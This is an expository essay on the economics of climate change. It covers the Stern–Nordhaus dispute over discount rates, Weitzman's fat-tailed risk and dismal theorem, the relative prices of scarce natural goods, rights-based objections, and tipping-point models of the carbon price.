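The exchange is worthwhile if r exceeds g by less than about 1.6 percentage points. The last two rows show that the argument hardly depends on pure time preference, since the exchange is just as clearly not worthwhile when δ is zero and η is higher.

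In his working paper, Nordhaus attributed Stern's conclusions to a near-zero δ. He gave a better diagnosis in the abstract of the published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2007), where he attributed them to a near-zero δ "combined with a specific utility function", meaning the one with η at 1.

Weitzman's formula also depends on the damage being a fixed share of output. If the damage were a fixed sum of money, it would not grow with the economy, and only r would matter. If that sum equaled 5 percent of today's output, the ratio would be 1.2 with Stern's values and about 0.01 at a rate of 6 percent.

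### How much less a dollar matters to the rich

Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, agreed with Stern that δ should be close to zero but criticized his choice of η. *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007) is the fullest account of that exchange. It is partisan, because Ackerman wrote it for the campaign group Friends of the Earth and sided with Stern.

With η at 1, a 1 percent gain in income counts the same whoever receives it. An extra $10 for someone living on $1,000 a year counts as much as an extra $1,000 for someone living on $100,000. Dasgupta thought this showed too little concern for the poor and suggested an η between 2 and 4. If our descendants will be richer than us, we are the poor in this comparison, so caring more about inequality means doing less for them.

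Dasgupta's other objection concerned saving. Weitzman made the same objection with a simple formula for the share of income that a family should save if it expects a constant return r:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With δ at zero and η at 1, the family should save everything it earns, whatever the return. With η at 3 it should save a third, which people might actually do. But the formula assumes that consumption grows only because people save. The economist Brad DeLong replied that if technical progress is included, Stern's parameters imply ordinary rates of saving. The objection about inequality doesn't depend on that assumption and is the stronger of the two.

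Stern answered that anyone who accepts an η as high as Dasgupta's should put radical redistribution from today's rich to today's poor high on the political agenda. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, a dollar is worth 10 times as much to the poorer one when η is 1, and 1,000 times as much when η is 3. Stern's argument is effective against a government that uses a high η to justify not helping future generations but ignores it when setting its aid budget. It has less force against Dasgupta, whose views also call for substantial redistribution today, and it doesn't show that η is 1.

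The parameter also does two jobs at once, because it measures aversion to risk as well as aversion to inequality. Raising η makes losses to rich people count for less, but makes the worst outcomes count for more. In PAGE, the first effect was much larger. Ackerman reports how the loss of 10.9 percent changed when Stern's team altered one assumption at a time:

| Change | Loss "now and forever" |
|---|---|
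| None | 10.9% |
| δ raised to 1.5% | 3.3% |
| η raised to 2 | 3.4% |
| Every uncertain assumption fixed at its most likely value | 3.3% |
| No catastrophes | 8.0% |
| Damage rises with the cube of temperature | 34.2% |

Stern's team pointed out that a loss of 3.3 percent is still more than the 1 percent that prevention would cost. Their table also suggests that the size of the loss depends on more than the discount rate. Ignoring uncertainty reduces the loss as much as raising δ to 1.5 percent does, and a steeper damage curve triples it. When Nordhaus put Stern's discount rate into his own model, DICE, the social cost of carbon rose from less than 5.50 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide to about 43. Stern's own estimate was about 85, so the discount rate raised the figure about eightfold and other differences between the models then doubled it.

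Kenneth Arrow went further in Stern's support. Using an η of 2 and the more responsive climate, he found that Stern's policy passes for any δ below 8.5 percent, far above anything anyone had proposed. But this result is sensitive to when the losses occur. One can get almost the same number by treating climate change as a steady drag that lowers growth from 1.3 to 1.2 percent a year, starting at once, whereas most of Stern's losses come much later. If they follow the path Nordhaus described, the highest δ at which the policy passes is between 1 and 1.5 percent. So with η at 2, paying 1 percent of output a year is justified at Stern's own δ but not at the one Weitzman attributed to most economists.

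### Market rates or ethics

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how to choose δ and η. Nordhaus used what economists call the descriptive approach, which bases the values on how people actually save and invest. Stern used the prescriptive approach, which bases them on a judgment about how much weight other people ought to get.

For Nordhaus, δ and η must together match the return on capital, r. If capital earns 5.5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent, the Ramsey rule requires δ to be 3.5 percent when η is 1, 1.5 percent when η is 2, and minus 0.5 percent when η is 3. He would accept any of these pairs as a description of the economy, but not a pair that implied a return of 1.4 percent. Because his position was about r, much of the quarrel over whether δ is immoral did not address it.

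The descriptive approach is attractive because it doesn't require economists to impose their own ethical views. Weitzman complained that Cline and Stern imposed the judgement of a philosopher-king, when economists are supposed to distinguish their own tastes from other people's. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, added that Stern had ignored a respectable ethical tradition, going back to David Hume, in which people may care more about those closer to them. On this view, just as parents favour their own children over strangers, the living might care less about more distant generations without doing anything wrong.

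Stern replied that a δ of 1.5 percent means telling your grandchildren that their lives matter half as much as yours because they were born 50 years later. Stern (2013) again found little support for what he called "discrimination by date of birth". Beckerman and Hepburn's analogy may justify a person in spending more on a daughter than on a stranger, but emissions are a harm as well as a failure to help, and it is harder to see how the analogy justifies a government in harming strangers.

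The descriptive approach also requires choosing among several market rates. Weitzman put the return on short-term American government debt at about 1 percent after inflation, and the return on shares at about 7 percent. Money is worth less in good times than in bad, so a project that pays most in good times should have to earn the higher rate. In the standard models climate damage is a share of output, so preventing it brings the largest benefit when the economy is largest, and the higher rate applies. Weitzman doubted that damage follows output so closely, because much of it falls on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. If only half of the benefit moves with the economy, the right rate over a century is 1.7 percent, close to Stern's.

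He reached a similar rate by assuming that nobody knows who is right and giving Stern's 1.4 percent and the critics' 6 percent an even chance each. Under this uncertainty, the quantities to average are the values of a future dollar, not the rates. A dollar in a century is worth 24.7 cents today at 1.4 percent and 0.25 cents at 6 percent. The average is about 12.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 2 percent, well below the 3.7 percent average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the combined rate falls closer to 1.4 percent.

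The British Treasury already used a falling discount rate for its own projects. Its 2007 guidance set the rate at 3.5 percent for the first years, then lowered it in stages to 2.5 percent after 75 years and 1 percent after 300. Over the first few decades, Stern therefore valued the future much more highly than the government that commissioned him usually did.

Weitzman concluded that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He thought the best argument for acting early was that it would insure against catastrophe, and he developed this argument over the following years.

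### The option of paying later

The Review's supporters did make the sequencing objection, though not in the part economists argued about. At the launch, Prime Minister Tony Blair warned that the world might lose the chance to control rising temperatures unless it took radical measures within 10 to 15 years. Stern thought it was already too late to hold greenhouse gases below 450 parts per million.

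Weitzman wrote that at current rates greenhouse gas concentrations would reach 550 parts per million in about half a century and then move, "essentially irreversibly", beyond any hope of holding warming to about 3°C. He saw the delay between emissions and warming as the source of Stern's urgency, but left it out of his own calculation for the sake of clarity. That calculation trades 1 percent now for 5 percent a century from now, with no dates in between, so it leaves out the option of paying later.

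Suppose instead that people can make the payment in any year, and that it always costs 1 percent of that year's output and prevents the loss of 5 percent in year 100. With the critics' values, r − g is 4 percentage points, so paying today returns 9 cents on the dollar and paying in year 30 returns 30 cents. In year 60 the benefit slightly exceeds the cost. The best plan is then to do nothing for 60 years and let richer people pay, which is a simple version of the reasoning behind the ramp.

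Now suppose the remedy is available only until year 30. At a rate of 6 percent, nobody buys it in time, because it returns only 30 cents for each dollar spent. People in year 60 would think it worth the price but could not buy it. Although the discount rate has not changed, leaving the problem to them now means that they suffer the loss instead of paying for the remedy.

The discount rate still matters in this example. On Stern's values, the remedy is worth buying in any year, so the deadline doesn't change the advice. His critics' values make it worth buying before the deadline only if it prevents a loss of more than about 16 percent of output. One also has to know when the option closes and how large the loss is.

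The economists of 2006 to 2008 debated both of these less carefully than they debated δ. PAGE included a catastrophe that became possible at an uncertain threshold averaging 5°C of warming. Its chance rose by 10 percentage points with each further degree, and it cost 5 to 20 percent of output. But the model averaged and discounted this loss with the rest, and could not show which decisions had to come first. Leaving the catastrophe out lowered the total loss only from 10.9 to 8.0 percent.

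Nordhaus had not claimed that discounting settled the timing either, since he thought it also depended on irreversibility. He listed several ethical views that Stern had passed over, including a precautionary principle under which societies protect themselves against the worst path. His examples were stockpiles of vaccines, grain, oil and water, which people have to build up before they need them.

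Stern's team also denied that the case for action depended on PAGE. Only one of the 13 chapters in the first half of the Review dealt with such models. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, Dietz, Hope and colleagues included among their opponents people who accept the science but think that humans can adapt comfortably to whatever happens. The argument that richer descendants can pay depends on an assumption that is closer to this belief than to any value of δ.

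### Where the rates have settled

Experts have moved towards the lower end of the range. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, surveyed more than 200 experts about the right long-term rate for public projects. The median answer was 2 percent, and more than three quarters considered that rate acceptable. Most did not derive their answer from the simple Ramsey rule, so people who disagree about δ and η can still agree about r.

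Nordhaus has changed his position less. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives his baseline discount rate as 5.5 percent in 2007 and his preferred rate in recent work as 4.5 percent. He and the economist Lint Barrage have since revised his model as DICE-2023, which includes new discount rates and produces a much higher social cost of carbon and a lower optimal temperature path than earlier versions. His policy ramp has become steeper, although he still discounts the future at more than twice the rate that most of the surveyed experts would accept.

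In the United States, the official discount rate has changed with the administration. In 2003 the government told its agencies to use 3 percent for regulations that affect private consumption, based on the average return on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. As those returns fell to around 2 percent, the Biden administration lowered the rate. Its first estimate of the social cost of carbon was 51 dollars a tonne, using a 3 percent rate. Two years later its estimate was 190 dollars, using a new model and a 2 percent rate. The Cato Institute attributes most of that increase to the discount rate. It also notes that Nordhaus's 4.5 percent and Biden's 2 percent start from the same bond yields and differ in how they allow for risk and uncertainty.

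During Donald Trump's first term, the official social cost of carbon was 7 dollars or less. In January 2025, at the start of his second term, he signed an executive order directing agencies to stop considering that cost when they assess regulations, so an agency that follows the order gives climate damage no monetary value at any discount rate.

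## 2007 onward: catastrophic risk and goods that wealth cannot replace

Stern's critics could eliminate most of his damage estimate by raising δ or η. Two other objections to leaving climate damage to richer descendants hold even with a high rate of pure time preference. The first is that descendants may not be rich. The second is that even if they are, their money cannot replace what they will have lost.

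### Insurance against a poor future

Weitzman thought the dispute over discount rates had distracted from a better question: how much insurance to buy against a small chance of ruin. The returns on other investments can make up for mild warming, because people can spend them on air conditioners and sea walls. But such spending mostly protects what he called "indoor" consumption. He found it hard to imagine an investment that would make up for "outdoor" losses, such as mass extinction.

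An invented example shows how much a small chance of ruin can matter. Suppose that η is 2 and δ is 2 percent. There is a 99 percent chance that people in a century will consume 7.4 times as much as people do now, and a 1 percent chance that they will consume a tenth as much. Leaving pure time preference aside for a moment, an extra dollar is worth 1/55 of today's dollar in the good case and 100 of today's dollars in the bad one. On average it is worth

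0.99 × 1/55 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.02

Nearly all of this comes from the case of ruin, which almost certainly won't happen. A century of pure time preference (δ) then reduces the 1.02 dollars to about 14 cents, the same as discounting one dollar at 2 percent a year. If growth were certain, the rate would be 6 percent and the dollar would count for a quarter of a cent. A higher δ reduces both values by the same proportion, so the chance of ruin makes a sure dollar about 55 times as valuable whatever δ is.

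A dollar invested today helps people after a collapse only if it still has value then. Shares in companies would probably be worthless, so ordinary saving is poor insurance against a collapse. Cutting emissions can make the collapse less likely. If the ruin in the example would be permanent, reducing its probability from 1 percent to half a percent would justify a one-time payment today of about a quarter of a year's consumption.

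Ordinary ups and downs in growth have nothing like this effect. If yearly growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the Ramsey rule for a sure payment becomes

r = δ + ημ − ½η²s²

With μ and s both at 2 percent and η at 2, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points. The insurance argument therefore depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are, and past growth is a poor guide to that. In 2007 the IPCC expected average warming of 2.8°C in a hundred years, with a standard deviation of about 1.6°C. Weitzman inferred a roughly 3 percent chance of more than 6°C.

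### Fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part far from the middle, where outcomes are extreme. As outcomes get more extreme, probabilities fall exponentially or faster in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat tail, for example as a power of the distance from the middle.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He gave both a median of 3°C.

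| Warming of at least | Chance with a thin tail (normal) | Chance with a fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

These curves differ only where there are no observations, so evidence about ordinary warming is little help in distinguishing them. But their probabilities at 10°C differ by a factor of 20,000.

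There is also a physical reason to expect a long tail. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. With feedbacks the warming is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedbacks. As f approaches 1, small additions to it have enormous effects. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took an estimate that warming soils and oceans would release enough greenhouse gas to add 0.067 to f. If S would otherwise be 3°C, this raises it only to 3.6°C. But it raises 7°C to 11.5°C, and 10°C to 22.6°C. From this he drew what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C.

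Those figures now look too high. In 2021 the IPCC put the very likely range of climate sensitivity at 2 to 5°C, although that range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks Weitzman wanted to include.

### The dismal theorem

The theorem concerns what a sure unit of consumption in the distant future is worth today. Set today's consumption at 1, let C be consumption in about two centuries, and let β be the weight that remains on wellbeing after pure time preference. The value of the sure unit is

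E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where y is the logarithm of C and f(y) gives the probability of each value of y. The term e^(−ηy) is the worth of an extra unit to people at that level of consumption, and it grows exponentially as y falls.

If y follows a bell curve of known width, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep the integral finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence, which means averaging over all the widths that the evidence leaves possible. The widest curves supply almost all of the probability far from the middle, so the average has fat tails even though each bell curve has thin ones. With n observations and prior beliefs of strength k, the average's tail falls in proportion to |y|^(−(n+k)). More evidence makes the tail fall faster, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power of |y|, so the integral is infinite for any finite n.

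Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would mean paying almost anything today for a little more consumption in the worst futures. Discounting doesn't avoid this conclusion, because infinity multiplied by β is still infinite, however small β is.

The infinity comes entirely from levels of consumption at which everyone would already be dead. If η is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, so the total can stay finite only if each halving is less than a quarter as likely as the one before. In a tail that falls as the 20th power of the number of halvings, this holds only until about the 14th halving. By then, someone who began with 10,000 dollars a year would be living on about 60 cents a year.

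The theorem assumes that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that the value of an extra dollar then rises without limit. It also needs a prior that gives very wide distributions some probability, however small. And because the model has only two periods, nobody in it can learn that things are going badly and change course.

Weitzman did not think people should give up everything to prevent climate change. He proposed limiting the value of avoiding the worst outcomes by using a figure for civilization similar to the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. He presumed that the figure for civilization would be very large.

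### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

Where Weitzman's dismal theorem holds, society's expected loss is indefinitely large and cost-benefit analysis cannot be used (Nordhaus 2010). In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how economists choose probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of uncertain situations.

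In a 2011 symposium with Weitzman, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck replied that it made little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit. If that value has a ceiling, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

In Weitzman's own figures, for example, if greenhouse gases stabilize at 700 parts per million, the thin-tailed curve gives a 29 percent chance of at least 5°C of warming, and the fat-tailed curve gives 25 percent. The fat-tailed curve puts more probability on the extremes, which leaves less for outcomes that are merely very bad. Someone who thinks 5°C would be about as bad as things could get should therefore worry more if the tail is thin.

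In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), Weitzman agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity by capping utility or cutting off the tail, but argued that the result then depends heavily on where they set the limit. Likewise, in the invented example, if ruin means consuming a hundredth of today's level instead of a tenth, the average value of the future dollar rises from about 1 to about 100, before discounting for pure time preference. Nobody has evidence that could settle which consumption level to assume.

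Weitzman made a rough calculation to show how hard it is to find a comfortably low cap. Americans value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million, the fat-tailed curve gives about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. If that much warming meant the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid it. He admitted that the calculation had many serious flaws. For example, it ignores that the disaster would be centuries away.

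Weitzman's criticism of the standard damage estimates is more convincing. In Nordhaus's model of the time, 10°C of warming cost 19 percent of output. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for two centuries, people would be 55 times richer than today without the warming and 44 times richer with it. The second figure is equivalent to growth of 1.9 percent a year. Yet a heat-stress study he cites found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills within about six hours. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant his formula for such temperatures. But using it there assumes that descendants will be rich whatever happens, so the results can't be evidence that they will be.

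He also conceded that a fat tail of temperatures is not enough by itself, since extreme warming matters little if the damage formula assigns it small losses. The theorem survives only as a warning that the recommended policy can depend on guesses about extremes. That is a reason to buy more insurance, but the theorem provides no way to calculate how much.

Such reasoning also applies to risks other than climate change. Weitzman listed several, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway rogue computers". If a rule called for spending nearly everything on any one of them, society could not follow it for all of them.

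### When insurance has to come early

The insurance argument is about how much weight to give bad outcomes, while the sequencing objection is about when people can still prevent them. A fat tail doesn't by itself rule out waiting, because if people could see a catastrophe coming and quickly reverse course, the best plan would be to learn how bad it would be and then act. Weitzman made this point himself, and called it the critics' last line of defence.

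Weitzman doubted that it works for carbon dioxide. According to the research he cites, if all emissions stopped, about 70 percent of the extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a hundred years and about 40 percent after a thousand. From a peak of 800 parts per million, the concentration would fall only to about 650 in the first century. People who discovered at the peak that climate sensitivity was high would have to live with much of the warming, however rich they were.

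The insurance argument therefore supports early cuts only when combined with the sequencing objection. It also strengthens that objection, because a small chance of crossing a point of commitment may not justify much spending if people would still be rich afterwards, but can justify a great deal if crossing it might leave them destitute.

In 2007 Weitzman favoured a middle course, in which governments would raise carbon prices along the ramp while they looked for early signs of disaster and studied emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. After ten or twenty years they could still declare "all-out war" on emissions. He accepted that this would fail if the warning came too late, as Stern expected, but thought research should decide the question. An emergency measure that worked would weaken the sequencing objection by postponing the deadline.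 But it would have to be ready before the emergency, so governments would still have to pay for it in advance.

### Why nature gets more expensive

The other objection would hold even if growth were certain. The Ramsey rule treats consumption as a single quantity, but an economy can produce more phones and flights every year without producing more coral reefs. As manufactured goods become plentiful, people will give up more of them to keep the reefs.

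Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out what this means for discounting in *Discounting and Relative Prices* (2007). In *Climate Economics* (2008), Heal credits Fisher and the economist John Krutilla with an earlier version of the idea, in which wilderness becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Heal also shows that an economy with many goods has a separate discount rate for each, and that the rate can be negative for a good that is disappearing.

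Suppose that people consume manufactured goods C and environmental goods E, and that their wellbeing depends on the combination

[(1 − γ)C^(1−1/σ) + γE^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the importance of environmental goods, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can replace one kind of good with the other. If σ is very large, more of one kind makes up for less of the other at a nearly fixed rate. If σ is close to zero, extra phones are almost no use to someone short of clean water.

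The price of the environmental good, in units of manufactured goods, is the ratio of what a little more of each adds to wellbeing:

p = γ/(1 − γ) · (C/E)^(1/σ)

If manufactured goods grow at a rate g_C and environmental goods at g_E, this price rises at

(g_C − g_E)/σ

The increase is called the relative price effect. Economists subtract it from the discount rate for manufactured goods to get the discount rate for a loss of nature.

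The rate for manufactured goods also changes a little, because their value depends on how much nature people have to go with them. If θ is the share of environmental goods in the total value of consumption, the full formula is

r = δ + [(1 − θ)η + θ/σ] · g_C + θ(η − 1/σ) · g_E

When θ is small, this is close to the ordinary Ramsey rule, δ + ηg_C, and the rate for environmental goods is close to

δ + ηg_C − (g_C − g_E)/σ

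Weitzman attributed to most economists a δ of 2 percent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, which make r 6 percent. If σ is 0.5 and the supply of nature stays constant, its relative price rises by 4 percent a year, so the discount rate for losses of nature is only 2 percent. The table shows how this affects a loss in 100 years that would be worth a dollar at today's prices.

| σ | Growth of environmental goods | Rise in relative price | Net discount rate | The loss counts for |
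|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0.25 cents |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0.7 cents |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1.8 cents |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 2% | 14 cents |
| 0.5 | −1% | 6% | 0% | 1 dollar |
| 0.5 | −1.5% | 7% | −1% | 2.72 dollars |

The short formula is exact in the rows where σ is 0.5, because η equals 1/σ there and the terms containing θ cancel. In other cases θ matters, and it may not stay small. If σ is 0.5 and the amount of nature stays constant, environmental goods that make up 1 percent of the value of consumption today would make up 7 percent in a century and about 36 percent in two centuries.

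None of this requires a low δ. In the row with σ at 0.5 and a constant supply of nature, the growth term is zero and the remaining 2 percent is δ, the rate of pure time preference. Descendants may be seven times richer, but they will have no more nature than we do, so growth gives no reason to discount the loss of nature.

### How replaceable is nature?

Climate models already had an answer to this question built in, with little discussion. Weitzman points out that treating damage as a share of output implies that σ is about 1, so people can make up for a hotter planet fairly easily by consuming more. Nordhaus had argued that serious warming would matter less because there would be more output to offset it. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus's confidence came partly from his choice of formula.

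He suggested instead subtracting a loss that depends only on temperature from the wellbeing people get from consumption. With η at 2, this is equivalent to a σ of 0.5. Doubling everyone's income then leaves the harm from a degree of warming unchanged, but makes people willing to pay four times as much to avoid it. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson had already put an equivalent formula into Nordhaus's model in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). According to Weitzman, they found that this made the model's optimal emissions cuts much deeper and its optimal carbon tax much higher, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

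Heal argued that σ is probably below 1. People need a minimum of water, air and food, all of which ultimately come from nature, and production needs a minimum of energy because of the second law of thermodynamics. He also thought that σ varies, because substitution is nearly impossible close to the minimum and gets easier when people have plenty of both kinds of goods. A single value that is about right for the loss of a park can therefore be badly wrong for the loss of a water supply.

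Measurements support the objection less than Heal's reasoning does. Economists usually infer σ from how people's willingness to pay for nature rises with their income. If it rises less than proportionally, σ is above 1. Moritz Drupp used such evidence in *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods* (2018). He found that σ initially averages about 2, then falls over time towards the range below 1 as nature approaches the minimum people need. With those figures, the relative price effect starts at about 1 percentage point, not 4.

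These estimates come mostly from surveys about modest changes, such as cleaner rivers or larger nature reserves, so they provide little evidence about the loss of an entire ecosystem. They are therefore most uncertain for the losses that matter most to the argument about irreversible damage.

People who expect growth to make up for losses can also reply that someone will invent substitutes, as when kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps and synthetic fertilizer replaced guano. Rising prices encourage such inventions, so a σ measured with today's technology may understate how easily people could substitute other goods for nature in a century. The reply is strongest where people value nature for a service that something else could provide, such as a reef's protection against floods, which a sea wall can replace. It is much weaker where people value the reef itself, because an artificial reef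 would not preserve what they wanted to keep. People who need the service must also have the substitute by the time the original is gone, so relying on a future invention is safer when they could reverse the loss if the invention failed to appear.

Heal also relays the economist Karl-Göran Mäler's point that national accounts usually leave out the depletion of natural resources, so they can count it as productivity. When they do, forecasts based on them overstate how fast people are getting richer, and a discount rate that uses those forecasts is too high.

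### Recent estimates

Drupp and Martin Hänsel added relative prices to Nordhaus's model in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* (2021). This raised the social cost of carbon by more than 50 percent in their central case, as much as lowering δ by 0.6 percentage points would have. The change is substantial but much smaller than the difference between Stern and Nordhaus.

In *Accounting for the Increasing Benefits from Scarce Ecosystems* (2024), Drupp and colleagues proposed that governments include the effect in their ordinary appraisals of public projects. They estimated that rising incomes alone should increase the value given to ecosystem services over a century by more than 130 percent. A simple calculation gives this figure. If the discount rate is 2 percent and the relative price also rises by 2 percent a year, the two cancel, and a yearly benefit of 1 has a present value of 100 over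 a century, compared with about 43 without the price rise.

In a study published in January 2026, Bernardo Bastien-Olvera, a climate scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and his colleagues included damage to fisheries, marine farming, corals, mangroves and seaports in an established climate-economy model. Most earlier models had left this damage out. Including it raised the social cost of carbon from 51 to 97 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

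Much of the increase of about 90 percent could come simply from counting losses that had previously been left out. Some of these, such as damage to seaports, can be repaired with money, so the increase doesn't measure how irreplaceable the ocean is. The model also needs a value of σ for each kind of benefit. James Rising, an economist at the University of Delaware who did not take part, told Eos that the values for intangible benefits such as enjoyment were simple, though he found the work convincing. Bastien-Olvera considers the total conservative because it leaves out the habitat that seagrass provides and the value people place on the existence of deep-sea animals.

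### When scarcity supports acting early

The relative price effect makes a future loss larger but does not imply a deadline for acting. If descendants could restore a reef at any time, its rising value would give them a reason to do so, and they would have more money to pay for it. Scarcity alone can therefore be compatible with leaving the cost to them.

The earlier remedy, which costs 1 percent of output and is available only until year 30, returned just 30 cents on the dollar with the critics' values. The return is higher if the remedy prevents the loss of something that can't be restored, such as the reef. Suppose that loss occurs a century from today and the environmental good is worth 5 percent of output at today's prices. With σ at 0.5 and a constant supply, the good's relative price rises by 4 percent a year while output grows by 2 percent, so after a century the same loss is worth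 about 37 percent of output. Buying the remedy in year 30 then returns about 2.25 dollars for each dollar spent.

With the same 6 percent discount rate on money and the same deadline, the remedy is now worth buying before the deadline, which it wasn't when wealth could replace the loss. The calculation assumes the loss is small compared with what remains of the good, so it would undervalue a larger loss, which would make the remaining supply scarcer.

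### Harms that compensation doesn't permit

Even a correct price may be the wrong basis for deciding whether to destroy something. Baer (2007), in *The worth of an ice-sheet*, criticized Stern for hiding such decisions inside a single estimate of catastrophic damage. Stern's own chart of climate risks showed that irreversible melting of Greenland's ice became possible at about 1.5°C of warming and a severe risk by 3°C. The melting could eventually raise the sea by six or seven metres. Yet in 1,000 runs of PAGE, catastrophic damage was effectively zero up to about 3°C, so the calculation gave the ice sheet almost no value at the temperatures where Stern thought it might be lost.

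Baer's complaint holds at any discount rate, because discounting has no effect on a loss that the model leaves out. He expected economists to answer that people who really valued the ice sheet would already be making sacrifices to save it. He replied that society has to decide what the ice sheet is worth, and that people's present behaviour doesn't settle the question.

The philosophers Simon Caney and Henry Shue go further and base their objection on rights. Caney argues that people have human rights to life, health and subsistence, and that climate change threatens all three. If so, someone who causes a drought that starves a farmer has wronged the farmer, even if the emissions made other people rich enough to cover the loss many times over. Similarly, a person may not break a stranger's leg and leave a generous cheque, even if the stranger is wealthy. Someone who commits such a wrong owes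 compensation, but being able to pay it does not give them permission to commit the wrong.

This objection goes further than Cowen and Parfit's question about whether anyone will pay the compensation, because it remains even if they do. It also doesn't depend on either term of the Ramsey rule, since a right not to be killed does not weaken over time or as people get richer.

The difficulty is applying it to risk. Almost everything a society does, even building roads, slightly raises somebody's chance of dying. A rule against imposing any risk of grave harm would forbid nearly all of it, so a defender of rights has to say how much risk is too much, and comparing costs and benefits is one natural way to do that. Rights can also conflict, since poor people may need cheap energy to escape the deprivation that the rights are meant to prevent. Shue answers by separating subsistence emissions from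 luxury emissions. Someone who burns fuel to cook has a claim that someone flying on holiday lacks, but a general appeal to growth protects both equally.

Parfit raised the deeper problem that a large change in climate policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people will exist. Those who live in the warmer world would never have existed in the cooler one, so it is hard to say that the policy that warmed it made them worse off. This is less of a problem for the rights view than for a view based on compensation, because everyone who comes to exist can have a right to safe conditions, whether or not they could have had a better life. But not all philosophers accept that an action can violate the rights of someone who would otherwise never have been born.

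A rights-based objection can apply even without a deadline, since a harm that people could repair later may still wrong those who suffer it in the meantime. But if descendants can stop the harm before anyone suffers it, leaving the work to them may cost them money without violating their rights to life or health. Once they can no longer stop it, our delay exposes them to a harm that nobody may impose on them for profit, so the growth gained by waiting does not excuse it.

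## 2012 to 2018: tipping points enter the economic models

Between 2012 and 2018, several groups of economists built models that combined a tipping point with economic growth and a carbon tax, which the catastrophe models of the 1990s had not done. Two groups started from Nordhaus's model, DICE, and kept his discounting, so their results show how much an irreversible threshold matters to someone who rejects Stern's ethics.

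The delay was partly due to limited computing power. A planner who doesn't know when the climate will reach a tipping point needs a plan for every possible date. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, needed a few million processor hours on a supercomputer to solve and check one such model.

### How a hazard-rate model works

In the model, the yearly chance of tipping, called the hazard, rises with temperature. If the hazard is 0.25 percent for each degree of warming since the start, it is 0.5 percent in a year when the world is 2°C warmer. The probability that the world has tipped by a given date is 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly hazards up to that date. A century at 2°C makes S equal to 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of tipping.

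Tipping then moves the economy into a state it never leaves. In the simplest version, this lowers output by a fixed share in every later year, even if the planet cools again.

The planner knows all of this except when tipping will happen. Economists find the best plan by working backwards. They first solve for the best policy in a world that has already tipped, which gives V₁, the total discounted wellbeing from then on. Then they solve for the world before tipping, whose total is V₀. Each year the planner chooses how much to consume, invest and emit, knowing that with probability h the future will be worth V₁ instead of V₀.

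The carbon price follows from this. An extra tonne of carbon raises the hazard by a small amount h′, the marginal hazard, and tipping would cost V₀ − V₁. For each year that the tonne stays in the air, it therefore costs h′ · (V₀ − V₁) in expected wellbeing. Dividing by U′(C), the wellbeing from one more dollar, turns this into money:

cost per year = h′ · (V₀ − V₁) / U′(C)

The added carbon price is the sum of these yearly costs, discounted to today. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018), in *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes*, show that when the economy has settled into a steady state the sum is

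added carbon price = h′ · (V₀ − V₁) / [(δ + k + h) · U′(C)]

where k is the rate at which carbon leaves the air. The hazard h is part of the discount rate because avoiding a disaster is worth nothing once the disaster has happened. The formula contains both of the opposite effects that economists found in the 1990s: the price rises with the marginal hazard and falls with the hazard itself. In one of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's simulations, halving the hazard at every level of carbon slightly raised the best carbon tax, from 71 to 73 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

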